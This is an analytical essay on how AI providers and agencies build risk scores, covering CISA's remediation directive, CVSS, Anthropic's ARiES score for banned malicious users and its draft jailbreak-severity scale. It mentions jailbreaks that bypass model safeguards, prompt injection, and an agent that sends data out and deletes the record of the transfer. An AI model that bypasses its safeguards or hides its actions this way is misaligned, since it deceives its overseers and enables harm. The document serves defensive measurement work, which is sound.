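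No system that adds up fixed points could reproduce this table. In the top row, automation alone brings the deadline forward to 60 days and total control alone changes nothing, so automation would have to be worth more points. In the bottom row, total control alone leads to a repair within three days and a forensic check, while automation alone leads to the repair without the check, so total control would have to be worth more. CISA may have reasoned that attackers already using a flaw have less need of automation, and that the main concern then is what they can do once inside.

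The worked example shows how much the new order relies on circumstances that the basic CVSS score leaves out. Suppose attackers could automate the attack on the web server and would gain total control. The agency has 60 days if the server is internal and the flaw is not in the catalog, but only three days if the server faces the internet. The flaw's CVSS score is 9.8 in both cases.

CISA tried the scheme at one large agency before issuing the order. The security company Tenable reports in its guide *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) that only 1% of the cases there fell into the three-day category, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That suggests the scheme separates urgent work from the rest better than a score that puts more than half of all flaws at 7 or above. The trial does not show whether the deferred flaws stayed harmless.

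In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also warns that facts about automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify, and that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the catalog. CISA says that, for every known flaw, it publishes answers to every question except exposure. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that only 45.8% of listed flaws had SSVC data. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such data and so benefits if agencies think CISA's coverage is poor. The size of the gap still matters, because analysts will have to answer the missing questions themselves, and they may disagree about "total control" as they did about Scope.

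### What carries over to scoring people

FIRST's disclaimer did not stop a government from basing deadlines on CVSS. This is a warning for AI providers, including Anthropic, which attaches a similar disclaimer to ARiES. A provider that does not want its danger score to influence police referrals would do better to keep the score out of the referral file than to rely on a disclaimer.

Analysts would probably disagree when scoring malicious users too, perhaps more than they do when scoring vulnerabilities. Experienced professionals disagree even about whether a victim has to click on something, which is a fairly concrete question. How clear an actor's intent was and how sophisticated the actor seemed are much more open to interpretation. Having Claude grade sophistication might make the ratings more consistent, but a model can also make the same mistake every time.

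Providers could copy the test by Mell and colleagues with modest resources. A dozen investigators could compare pairs of anonymized cases and pick the more concerning one in each, and the provider could check whether its scores agree. Some of the investigators should come from outside the team that designed the score, to avoid the main weakness of the original test. Even then, the test would show only that the points reflect expert opinion. A decision table could also work for rating people, particularly where one fact should change the importance of another. For example, evidence of a real victim might make an actor's skill matter less.

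FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the answers behind it, so a reader can dispute a single answer and recalculate the result. It can do this because a flaw does not change in response to its score. Attackers may turn to flaws that defenders neglect, but they cannot change the properties of a flaw in someone else's web server to make it look less severe. This openness is harder to copy when scoring users, because a person who learns that using Claude Code adds points to their score can move part of the work to the chat window or spread it over several accounts. Publishing the full scoring rules would therefore help the people under investigation as well as the people checking the score. A provider could still show the answers to an outside auditor.

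EPSS is the hardest model for an AI provider to follow, because it has to be trained on observed outcomes. The same software flaw may exist on thousands of machines, and sensors around the world record attempts to exploit it, which produces thousands of new training examples each month. An AI provider, however, usually bans an actor and then can't observe what they do next. If the provider sees no attack by someone who scored 90, the ban may have worked, the score may have been wrong, or the person may have carried out the attack using another company's model.

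## Deciding what the score should measure and choosing its indicators

Someone who calls a user dangerous may mean that the user is malicious, that he is skilled, or that the AI helped him a lot. The designers of a danger score have to decide what it should measure before they choose indicators, because the same two users can rank in opposite orders depending on that decision.

Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced person who experiments with an agentic coding tool and accidentally produces working attack code that can spread by itself between machines. In our version, she is a hobbyist who keeps the code on a laptop that is rarely online. Our second example is an invented extortionist who broke into three companies last year with his own tools. He uses Claude only to translate ransom notes, and his latest note names a company he has not attacked yet.

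| Construct | Question | Who ranks higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent | Does the user mean to cause harm? | Extortionist | The hobbyist means no harm |
| Capability | How much harm could the user do with their own skills and resources? | Extortionist | He broke into companies without AI |
| Uplift received | How much did AI add to what the user could do anyway? | Hobbyist | She could not have written the code, whereas he could have used any translation program |
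| Harm done | What has happened to victims so far? | Extortionist | He has three victims and she has none |
| Expected future harm | How likely is further harm, and how large would it be? | Depends on the estimates | See below |
| Urgency | How much harm would a quick response prevent? | Extortionist | A warning could reach the next company in time |

Suppose the extortionist has a 90% chance of doing another $200,000 of damage, so his expected future harm is $180,000. If the hobbyist's code has a 1% chance of escaping and doing $50 million of damage, her expected future harm is $500,000 and she ranks above him, but if the chance is 0.3%, it is $150,000 and she ranks below him. The ranking therefore depends on whether the chance is 1% or 0.3%, which nobody can tell by reading a chat log.

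Uplift is also hard to measure, because it depends on what the user would have done without the model, which nobody observes. Even for harm done, which looks like the most factual of the six, designers have to decide whether to count everything the actor did or only the part that AI contributed. ARiES counts only consequences attributable to AI's involvement, so the extortionist's three break-ins would add almost nothing to his score.

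The stated purpose of ARiES is to find the cases that most deserve defenders' attention, which is closest to measuring urgency. But these cases can need different kinds of work. Guru and colleagues want the hobbyist's case to surface so that the company can add safeguards, which is a job for the people who maintain the model, while the extortionist's case needs an investigator. Neither team can tell from a single ranking of both cases what to do first.

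Other researchers have simplified the problem by measuring something narrower. *Do No Harm?* (2026) rates custom medical chatbots by what their makers seem to have intended. A language model compares each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions with OpenAI's usage policies and grades the risk of misuse from a written rubric. An expert review of borderline cases found high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Apparent intent is a clear construct, but a scammer can write a harmless description, and raters could then agree on a grade that is wrong.

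*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) measures something even narrower in AI agents, grading each by the worst action it took in a test. One defense had stopped every attack by the usual yes-or-no count, but the scale showed that it had still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope.

### Indicators that reflect a quality and indicators that make it up

Psychometricians distinguish reflective indicators, which result from the thing being measured, from formative indicators, which together make it up. If a nurse takes a patient's temperature with three thermometers, the readings are reflective indicators of fever. The fever causes all three, so they should agree, and if one doesn't, the nurse should suspect the thermometer. Income, education and occupation, which sociologists often use to measure social status, are formative indicators. A surgeon who loses her job loses status,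 but her education stays the same, and nobody would conclude that the education figure was faulty.

The difference determines what counts as evidence. The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k indicators on a common scale with an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With three indicators and an average correlation of 0.3, Cronbach's alpha is 0.56, well below the customary minimum of about 0.7. That would be a bad result for an anxiety questionnaire, but only weak evidence against a score that adds up Threat, Vulnerability and Impact, since there is no reason to expect clear intent to go with a capable model or many victims. A designer who tried to raise alpha by dropping the part that correlated least with the others might drop Impact.

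High consistency can be misleading too. Five classifiers trained on the same examples might have an average correlation of 0.8, which gives an alpha of 0.95, but they could still amount to one measurement repeated five times.

The three main parts of ARiES are formative, but its grade for technical sophistication looks reflective, because required expertise, operator skill, custom tools and depth of capability could all be signs of one underlying quality. Agreement among those four would be only weak evidence that they share such a quality, because Claude judges all of them from the same prompts and tool use. If a transcript looks impressive in one respect, Claude may grade it generously in the others.

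Sophistication correlates only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. In a formative score, a low correlation like this mainly means that the indicator adds information the others don't contain. Guru and colleagues take it as a sign that skill is a poor guide to how much uplift an actor gets from AI, but the rest of the score includes intent, attempts to avoid detection and classifier ratings, so it does not measure uplift.

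### Actor or product

Up to 35 of the 100 ARiES points depend on the model's capacity to enable the harm and on the interface. Whether those points belong in the score depends on what it is meant to measure. If the same person made the same request of a different product, a measure of uplift should change, because a better model gives more help, but a measure of intent or of the actor's own capability should stay the same.

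There is a good argument for including the product in the score. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats risk as a property of a whole deployment, including the model, its data and tools, the authority people delegate to it, and human oversight. Two deployments of the same model can carry very different risks. The survey's suggested score combines exposure, feasibility for the attacker, impact, the maturity of defenses and how easily defenders can observe what is happening. This suits a team deciding which system to fix, but the five components reveal little about a particular person. Even feasibility depends on the knowledge, access and money an attack requires, regardless of who carries it out.

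"Capacity to enable" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the help a model could have given or the help it gave. Suppose two people ask for ransomware, and Claude refuses one and helps the other. They get the same points under the first meaning, but under the second the person Claude refused gets fewer, although both may be equally malicious. A score for uplift should use the help each person received.

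A provider that needs both kinds of information can publish two subtotals, one for the actor and one for the product. Investigators deciding whether to call the police could then ignore the product subtotal, while engineers could sort by it.

### Facts counted twice

Repeating a measurement is useful when indicators are reflective, because random errors partly cancel out, but when they are formative, it gives one fact unintended extra weight.

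The clearest risk in ARiES comes from the safety classifiers. Automated safeguards helped find the 832 accounts, and classifier scores then count toward Impact. If the same classifier does both jobs, its mistakes affect both which accounts are included and how dangerous they appear. For example, a classifier that gives overly high scores to security professionals testing their own systems would flag them and then raise their danger scores for the same wrong reason. Suppose the classifier's errors are random and vary as much as the real differences between accounts, and both follow bell curves. Then error accounts for half of the gap between the average classifier score of flagged accounts and that of a typical account, wherever the provider sets the cut-off.

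A similar problem could affect accounts that Anthropic finds through intelligence partners and public sources. A partner's tip may bring an account to investigators' attention and then also raise its score under Threat, where ARiES counts threat intelligence signals. The higher score might be justified, since a link to a known hacking group is informative. But two equally dangerous people would get different scores if a partner knew about only one of them.

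Tool use could also count twice. Claude considers it when grading sophistication, and the interface adds points under Vulnerability, so someone who runs custom tools through Claude Code may score higher on both.

Designers can look for overlaps between items by changing one fact in a case file, scoring the file again and recording which items change. If several change, they should decide whether the fact should affect each of them. Working malware, for example, might reasonably affect both uplift and potential harm. When the classifier that flagged a case would also score it, the simplest remedy is to score the case with a different classifier, preferably one trained on different examples.

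### What the indicators miss

GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffolding, the code and tools an actor builds around a model that let the model carry out an attack with little human input. Neither the published ARiES indicators nor version 18 of ATT&CK, which Guru and colleagues used, covers this autonomous orchestration.

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, has since updated the catalog. Version 20, released on October 13, adds techniques that focus on AI or use it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees counts nine additions, including direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that hijack it. Codes for prompt injection describe attacks on AI systems, so they would not capture an intruder who uses their own AI agent to carry out a break-in.

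Any score that counts tactics also has to record which version of the catalog it uses, because MITRE can change how tactics are divided. In April 2026 it split "defense evasion", which 84.4% of the actors in Anthropic's data had used, into two tactics called stealth and defense impairment. Someone who disguises files and disables antivirus software now counts as using two tactics instead of one.

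Without waiting for MITRE, a provider could use tool logs to check how many steps an agent completed between human messages, whether it chose its own targets and whether it changed its approach after a failure. Anthropic says it is developing signals to detect multistep autonomous execution and decisions by the AI about where to go next, and these could become indicators.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* offers a way to score sequences of steps. It assigns its highest level, L6, when the steps combine into something worse than any one of them, as when an agent sends data to an outside address and then deletes the record of the transfer. A panel of leading AI models mostly reproduced the scale, but they all tended to miss these escalating chains. Claude could have the same weakness when it grades the work of malicious users, so applying a fixed rule to the logs may be safer.

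Orchestration may also become less informative about the actor. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffolding for anyone who downloads them. An indicator of what the agent did would remain useful, but one that treats scaffolding as a sign of skill would overrate people who had only installed it.

If the score is meant to measure uplift, the more serious omission is a no-AI baseline. No published ARiES indicator covers what the actor could have done without Claude. Investigators could at least record whether the person had tried the task before and whether ordinary software or public instructions would have been enough.

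### Findings built into the score

To avoid circularity, Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score before correlating the score with it. That was the right choice, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference it made.

The ranking with sophistication and the ranking without it have a reported correlation of 0.96. If the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is similar, and sophistication simply adds points to the rest, then its correlation of 0.28 with the rest implies that its points have about a third of the spread of the other points combined. Its correlation with the full score would then be about 0.54. Leaving sophistication in the score would have nearly doubled its apparent importance, because it would have been compared partly with itself.

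The top six actors kept the same order when the researchers removed sophistication from the score, which supports their claim that sophistication does not create the extreme scores. But actors lower in the ranking could still have moved. Among 832 actors, a rank correlation of 0.96 implies a typical shift (the root mean square) of about 68 places.

Guru and colleagues don't report the same correction for attack techniques such as lateral movement. If using lateral movement adds 8 points to a user's score, for example, the scoring rule accounts for most of the roughly 10-point gap between people who use it and everyone else. To correct for this, an analyst can remove every point that depends on the technique and compare the groups again.

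The same difficulty affects the claim about growth. The researchers say that the increase in actors at medium risk or above is concentrated among people using the heavily weighted techniques. If those techniques add points to the score, this result follows almost automatically from how the score is calculated. The growth in their use may be real, but a count of actors using each technique would show it without any score.

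Some of the markers are also based on very few actors. Fewer than 12 of the 832 actors used AI for remote services such as SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine. Yet this technique is listed as one of those three to five times more common among the highest-risk actors. If that group had 50 actors, two or three of them would have used it.

Circular findings can influence which cases investigators find next. Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch techniques that correlate with high ARiES scores. This is sensible if the techniques are dangerous, but the next dataset will probably contain more of them because Anthropic looked harder for them. If the new classifiers also feed into Impact, people who use these techniques may score higher too. Anthropic could guard against this by investigating a random sample of accounts that the new classifiers did not flag.

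### The interface puzzle

ARiES gives the chat window the fewest points, yet the interface made no detectable difference to actors' risk profiles. Guru and colleagues conclude that the interface has no bearing on how risky an actor's actions are. They point out that most actors used Claude Code, so the interface no longer distinguishes most of them from one another, but this doesn't explain why the people who used only the chat window did not score lower.

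Several explanations fit, and more than one may be true:

| Possible explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| The interface is worth very few points | Scoring the same case files again with only the interface changed barely moves the totals |
| Chat-only actors earn more points elsewhere | Average points for each indicator, by interface, show higher intent or impact for chat-only actors |
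| Anthropic selected unusually serious chat-only cases | Records of excluded accounts show that it set aside more of the milder chat-only cases |
| There were too few chat-only actors to detect a gap | Group sizes and a confidence interval show that a gap of several points is still possible |
| The researchers left interface points out of the comparison | A description of the method confirms it, and the full scores do differ |
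| "Risk profile" means tiers or a mix of techniques | The groups differ when researchers compare scores from 0 to 100 |

Small samples alone could make the two groups' average scores statistically indistinguishable, even if the interface rule works as its designers intended. Suppose that 80 actors used only the chat window, 500 used only coding tools, and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups. The difference between the averages would then have a standard error of 1.8 points, and a conventional significance test would miss a true gap of 3 points about six times in ten.

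Selection bias is also a plausible explanation, because Anthropic left out accounts with too little detail. A coding tool generates detail as it runs commands, but someone using the chat window has to type it. The chat-only users in the data may therefore be the ones who explained their plans at length, which would also earn them points for clear intent. The interface could then matter among all banned users but make no difference among the 832 in the data.

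The easiest test is to score the same files again with only the interface changed, since Anthropic already has the files and the scoring rules. It should also publish the confidence interval. If the interface adds only a point or two, Anthropic could drop it from the score without much effect on the ranking. If chat-only users lose more than that and make up the points on other indicators, dropping it would move them up the queue, and the decision should depend on whether the score is meant to reflect which product someone uses.

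### Writing the definition and the table

A provider can settle most of these questions on two pages before it scores anyone:

1. Name the decision the score will inform and the person who will make it.
2. Define the construct in one sentence, with a time period and a rule on whether the product counts. For an investigators' queue, the sentence could be: "The score ranks banned accounts by how much harm an investigator could prevent by opening the case this week."
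3. Write five or six pairs of contrasting cases, like the hobbyist and the extortionist, and ask investigators which case in each pair should rank higher under that definition. If they disagree, rewrite the sentence.
4. List the indicators in a table, recording what each one describes, whether it reflects the construct or helps make it up, and where the evidence comes from.
5. Change one fact at a time in a few case files to find overlaps, then look for cases in the pairs that the indicators cannot tell apart.
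6. List the comparisons that the scoring rules would partly determine, and recalculate the score without the relevant points before reporting any of them.

For the queue defined above, part of the table could look like this:

| Indicator | Describes | Role | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named target not yet attacked | Actor's plan | Helps make up urgency | Conversation, read by an investigator | Include |
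| Working attack code | What the actor obtained | Helps make up urgency | Test in an isolated system | Include, but don't count it again under skill |
| Steps completed without human input | Actor's use of the product | Helps make up urgency | Tool logs | Include, even without an ATT&CK code |
| Classifier's severity rating | Content of the conversation | Reflects severity | A classifier that did not flag the account | Include after checking for overlap |
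| Interface used | Product | None under this definition | Account logs | Record it, but give it no points |

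## Scaling, weighting and combining the indicators

The indicators in a danger score come in different forms, such as a classifier's output between 0 and 1, a count of machines, or an investigator's opinion that the intent was "clear". The standard guide to combining them is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, mainly for comparing countries. Two of its ten steps matter most here: putting the indicators on a common scale, then weighting and aggregating them.

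### Putting indicators on one scale

Min-max scaling, a common method, gives 0 to the lowest value in the data and 1 to the highest. If actors in a dataset each broke into between 0 and 100 machines, an actor who broke into 50 gets 0.5. If a new actor who broke into 10,000 is added, the score of the actor who broke into 50 drops to 0.005, even though that actor's behavior hasn't changed. Another method, the z-score, measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average. It is less sensitive to one extreme case, but it still depends on who else is in the data.

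Fixed limits avoid this problem. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, scales life expectancy between 20 and 85 years, whatever the range among countries in a given year. A provider could score the number of machines on a logarithmic scale, from 0 for 1 machine to 1 for 10,000, so that each tenfold increase adds 0.25. Choosing this scale is also a judgment, because it makes an increase from 1 machine to 10 count as much as an increase from 1,000 to 10,000.

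Ordered categories are harder to scale. If investigators rate intent and skill as low, medium or high, they supply an order but no distances. Suppose one actor has high intent and low skill, and another is medium on both:

| Points for low, medium and high | High intent, low skill | Medium on both | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 4 | High intent, low skill |
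| 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | Medium on both |

All three sets of points are consistent with the investigators' ratings, yet they give three different results. Anyone who adds such points assumes that the gaps between categories are known and that a step up in intent is equivalent to a known number of steps in skill. They also assume that skill adds the same amount of danger whatever the intent, which is doubtful because great skill adds a lot of danger if someone wants to shut down a hospital but little if they don't.

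Designers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by choosing points that reproduce investigators' comparisons of whole cases.

### What a weight means

When indicators are added together, their weights determine how much of one makes up for a loss in another. In ARiES, for example, ten points on Impact make up for ten points lost on Threat. The OECD handbook warns that people often read weights as measures of importance rather than as trade-offs. If a designer asks experts "How important is intent, out of 100?", their answers won't measure the trade-off. It is better to ask how much worse the consequences would have to be to make up for a given drop in intent.

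The handbook describes several ways to set weights. Experts can divide 100 points among the indicators, or a statistical method such as principal component analysis can derive weights from the correlations in the data. The statistical weights correct for overlapping information and don't reflect how strongly each indicator is related to danger, though the method looks more objective. If few actors have known victims, and having known victims is uncorrelated with the other indicators, the method could give that indicator very little weight.

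The top-level weights in ARiES (35/35/30) are close to equal, and replacing them with three equal shares would never change a total by more than 3.3 points. The points for items within each part, which Anthropic has not published, could matter more, as could how much each part varies from one actor to the next.

### Nominal weight and effective importance

If every actor got 30 points for Vulnerability, those points would make up a large share of every total but would not affect the ranking. How much an indicator affects the ranking therefore depends on its spread and its correlation with the other indicators, as well as its nominal weight.

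Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli proposed a way to measure this in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). They ask what fraction of the variance in the total an analyst could explain by knowing one indicator alone. When the relationship is a straight line, the answer is the squared correlation between the indicator and the total. For two parts with standard deviations s and t and a correlation of r, the importance of the first is

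(s + rt)² / (s² + t² + 2rst).

The maximum number of points affects the formula's result only through the spread. Suppose a score has just two parts, Threat and Vulnerability, each worth up to 35 points. Threat has a standard deviation of 12 points and Vulnerability only 3, perhaps because most actors use the same coding tool and similar models.

| Correlation between the two parts | Importance of Threat | Importance of Vulnerability |
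|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| −0.25 | 0.94 | 0 |

When Threat and Vulnerability are uncorrelated, Threat determines nearly all of the score, despite their equal maximums. With a correlation of 0.5, Vulnerability seems much more important, but mostly because it rises and falls with Threat. The two importance figures then add up to more than 1 because both count the shared part. With a slight negative correlation, Vulnerability has no correlation with the final score, even though it is worth up to 35 points.

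Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. An indicator's declared importance often differed greatly from its measured importance. In many cases, because of correlations in the data, no set of non-negative weights could produce the declared importance. William Becker and colleagues later published a method for finding the weights that come closest to a chosen target, in *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators* (2017).

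A provider should be careful with that method because it can magnify rating errors. In the uncorrelated example, Vulnerability would need four times its present weight to matter as much as Threat. If the small variations in Vulnerability ratings are mostly errors, the new weight would multiply those errors by four.

Technical sophistication, one of the ARiES indicators, probably has a correlation of about 0.54 with the full score. This is a rough estimate from the published figures, using the assumptions described earlier. Sophistication could therefore explain about 29% of the score's variance on its own. But Guru and colleagues found that dropping it barely changed the ranking, and the remaining indicators explain about 92% of the variance, so sophistication adds only about 8% that they don't supply. Both the 29% and the 8% are valid measures of how much sophistication matters, and a provider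 should publish both.

A component's effective importance depends on how scores vary across a group of actors. In one person's score, the points still count in full, so 20 extra points for Vulnerability raise the total by 20 even if Vulnerability rarely varies across the group.

### Anthropic's case for adding

The traditional formula multiplies the parts of the risk score, so a zero on any part makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues think this would miss two kinds of case. A novice who accidentally makes a worm (self-spreading attack code) would get a zero for threat because she means no harm. A criminal who uses Claude to write working malware would get a zero for impact until someone got hurt, which is too late for a system meant to catch such people early.

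These are good reasons not to multiply the ARiES ratings, but weaker reasons to reject multiplication in general, because both zeros come from putting the wrong quantity into the formula. When risk means expected loss, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and impact is the damage if it succeeds. The malware author's impact is then the damage his program would do, which is well above zero. The novice's threat is the small but nonzero chance that her worm gets loose, by accident or because someone steals it.

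Adding also doesn't solve the problem of missing information. If nobody knows whether the malware author has victims, a rater who gives him no points for Impact has treated "unknown" as "none". Adding only limits the resulting error to 30 points, the maximum for Impact. If he has 55 points for the other two parts, his total could be anywhere from 55 to 85, and a provider could report that range.

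Multiplying can mislead even with the right quantities. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox criticized such formulas, which US agencies were then using to decide which infrastructure to protect. One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations among its components. Suppose an account is equally likely to belong to a criminal who will certainly attack and do $1 million of damage or to a prankster who will do nothing. The average chance of an attack is 50% and the average damage is $500,000, which multiply to $250,000, but the expected loss is $500,000. If instead the person willing to attack could do no damage and the person able to do $1 million of damage would never attack, the product would still be $250,000, but the expected loss would be zero.

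Cox also objects that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous. The chance of an attack is especially hard to estimate because attackers react to defenders. Finally, he argues that ranking by risk does not show where to spend money, since it leaves out how much each measure would reduce the risk. Ten accounts that share one stolen toolkit might fill the top ten places in a queue, although investigating the first would resolve most of the other nine. Sums like ARiES also leave out how much each measure would reduce the risk.

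### Three actors with 58 points

Adding indicators together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. *CRESS* (2026), a scoring system for attacks on computer chips, gives a fault attack, which disturbs a chip to make it malfunction, 6.6 for exploitability and 5.3 for impact. It gives a hidden malicious circuit in a processor 3.8 for exploitability and 7.4 for impact. Their overall scores are 4.42 and 4.15, and *CRESS* treats them as similarly dangerous. But the fault attack is much easier to carry out and the hidden circuit does more damage, so a defender might want to respond to them differently.

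The same thing can happen with ARiES. In an invented example with three actors, A is a novice who made a worm by accident, B is a malware author with almost no sign of impact, and C is a moderately skilled thief with a few victims.

| Actor | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 33 | 20 | 58 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 3 | 58 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 18 | 58 |

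Dividing each part by its maximum lets us compare other ways of combining them, and gives A the values 0.14, 0.94 and 0.67. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three values, so one very low value sharply lowers an actor's score.

| Rule | A | B | C | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 58 | 58 | 58 | Tie |
| Average with half the weight on Threat | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.58 | B |
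| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.58 | C |
| Lowest value | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.57 | C |
| Highest value | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 | A |

Any of the three cases can rank first. The geometric mean ranks A and B last, and they closely resemble the two people Guru and colleagues were afraid of missing. This supports their decision, given what they wanted the score to do. But the sum only keeps A and B from falling in the ranking, and it hides the differences among the three cases.

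### The draft scale for jailbreaks

About a month after ARiES, Anthropic published a draft of another additive score, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). It rates jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, instead of people. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US government had put export controls on the model Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak. Anthropic wants the scale to let developers and governments discuss such findings in consistent terms.

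Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to the attacker's existing tools | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
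| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) illustrates the two extremes with a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and an attack example from common tutorials (CJS-0).

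Anthropic intends each level to be "several times more serious than the last". A sum can have that meaning if each extra point multiplies the harm by the same factor, whichever axis it comes from, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The magnitude scale for earthquakes works because seismologists take the logarithm of something they have measured. The CJS axes are not based on a measured quantity, and Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit".

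The condition is demanding. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4. Suppose the other axes do too, each level from CJS-1 to CJS-4 covers four points, and each level is five times as serious as the one before. One point then multiplies seriousness by about 1.5, and going from the lowest to the highest discoverability score multiplies it by 5. But the real difference can be much larger, because a jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter may have no malicious users, while one posted on a popular forum may have thousands. To make the levels mean what Anthropic wants, someone would have to estimate the effect of each step on each axis and set the points accordingly.

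Under the assumed bands, a small change in one rating can also move a jailbreak from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A public, effortless and universal jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0. If a rater decides that it adds slightly more than nothing, it gets 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 points, which is CJS-4. A secret technique that produces expert-level attacks on one vulnerability at the first attempt gets 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8 points, or CJS-2. Reviewers could raise the secret technique's rating, since Anthropic lists severe individual outputs as a reason to do so even when the technique is narrow, but they could not lower the universal jailbreak's rating.

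This one-way rule pushes the average rating upward. If ten of 100 jailbreaks start one level too high and ten start one level too low, the errors cancel out in the average. Once reviewers have corrected the ten low ratings, the average is a tenth of a level too high. There are still reasons for the rule. Underrating a dangerous jailbreak may do more harm than overrating a harmless one, and a developer has an interest in lower ratings for its own model. An outside panel with the power to lower ratings would protect against that self-interest without pushing up the average.

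The stop at zero is easier to defend, even though Guru and colleagues rejected the same property for ARiES. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools does no extra harm, whereas a malicious person who got nothing useful from Claude may still be dangerous. But the rule gives great power to whoever judges capability gain. Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could reproduce the demonstrations that led to the export controls. On that evidence, Anthropic could have rated the finding CJS-0. Resilient Cyber warns that companies will struggle to win trust for a scale they maintain and apply to their own models, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit.

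A CJS level is incomplete without a date, because capability gain also changes with time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would get CJS-0.

It is also incomplete without the setting where the model is used, which none of the four axes covers. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since proposed a jailbreak rating modeled on CVSS that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

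### Other ways to combine the evidence

A geometric mean suits a score for which all the parts are necessary and the ratings are accurate near zero. Otherwise it can be erratic. For actor B, one more point for Impact would raise the geometric mean about nine times as much as one more point for Threat, so a small error in his weakest rating would have a large effect. If A's Threat score were zero, a provider could avoid a total of zero by setting a minimum value for each part. Her total would then depend heavily on the minimum chosen, since a minimum of 0.01 would give her 0.18 and a minimum of 0.1 would give her 0.40.

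The Human Development Index switched from an ordinary average to a geometric mean in 2010. The economist Martin Ravallion showed that the new formula had the side effect of putting much less weight on longevity in poor countries than in rich ones, so a poor country with falling life expectancy could improve its score through a little economic growth.

A minimum rule goes further and uses the lowest part's score as the result. A milder version uses one part to cap the score. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) applies such a cap to AI systems that test networks for weaknesses. If the AI has only reached a flaw, without reading any data, the CVSS score cannot exceed 6.9. Reading data raises the cap to 8.9, changing data to 9.4, and running code on the target to 10. The system records potential severity separately, so an unproven worst case stays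 on record. This approach would suit the case of Anthropic's malware author, who would get a low score for harm shown so far and a second score for what his program could do.

By contrast, a maximum rule, like the worst-action grade in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades an agent by its worst action, so good behavior elsewhere can't lower the grade. But an agent that leaks one file gets the same grade as an agent that leaks a thousand, unless the steps form an escalating chain.

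Designers can also avoid combining parts by asking a single question. *CyberDualEval* (2026) grades the attack code that models produce on a four-level scale, according to what the code enables and how much work remains before someone could do harm with it. At the lowest level, the code only shows that a bug exists, for example by crashing a program, and an expert would have to do major new research to turn it into an attack. Code that gives access to internal network services ranks higher, even if an attacker would still have to adapt it to the target. The difficulty of writing the code doesn't affect the grade. For banned users, the equivalent question would be how much work remained to turn what they got from the model into a real attack. This would measure closeness to harm but not intent, which a provider would need to rate separately.

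Decision trees like SSVC can account for intent without assigning it points. An investigator might first ask whether the user has named a target. If so, the case goes to someone who can warn the target. If not, the investigator asks whether the model produced working attack code. If it did, the case goes to the safeguards team, whether or not the user meant harm. The tree doesn't specify how much of one indicator makes up for another, but its designers still make value judgments when they choose the order of the questions and the action at the end of each path.

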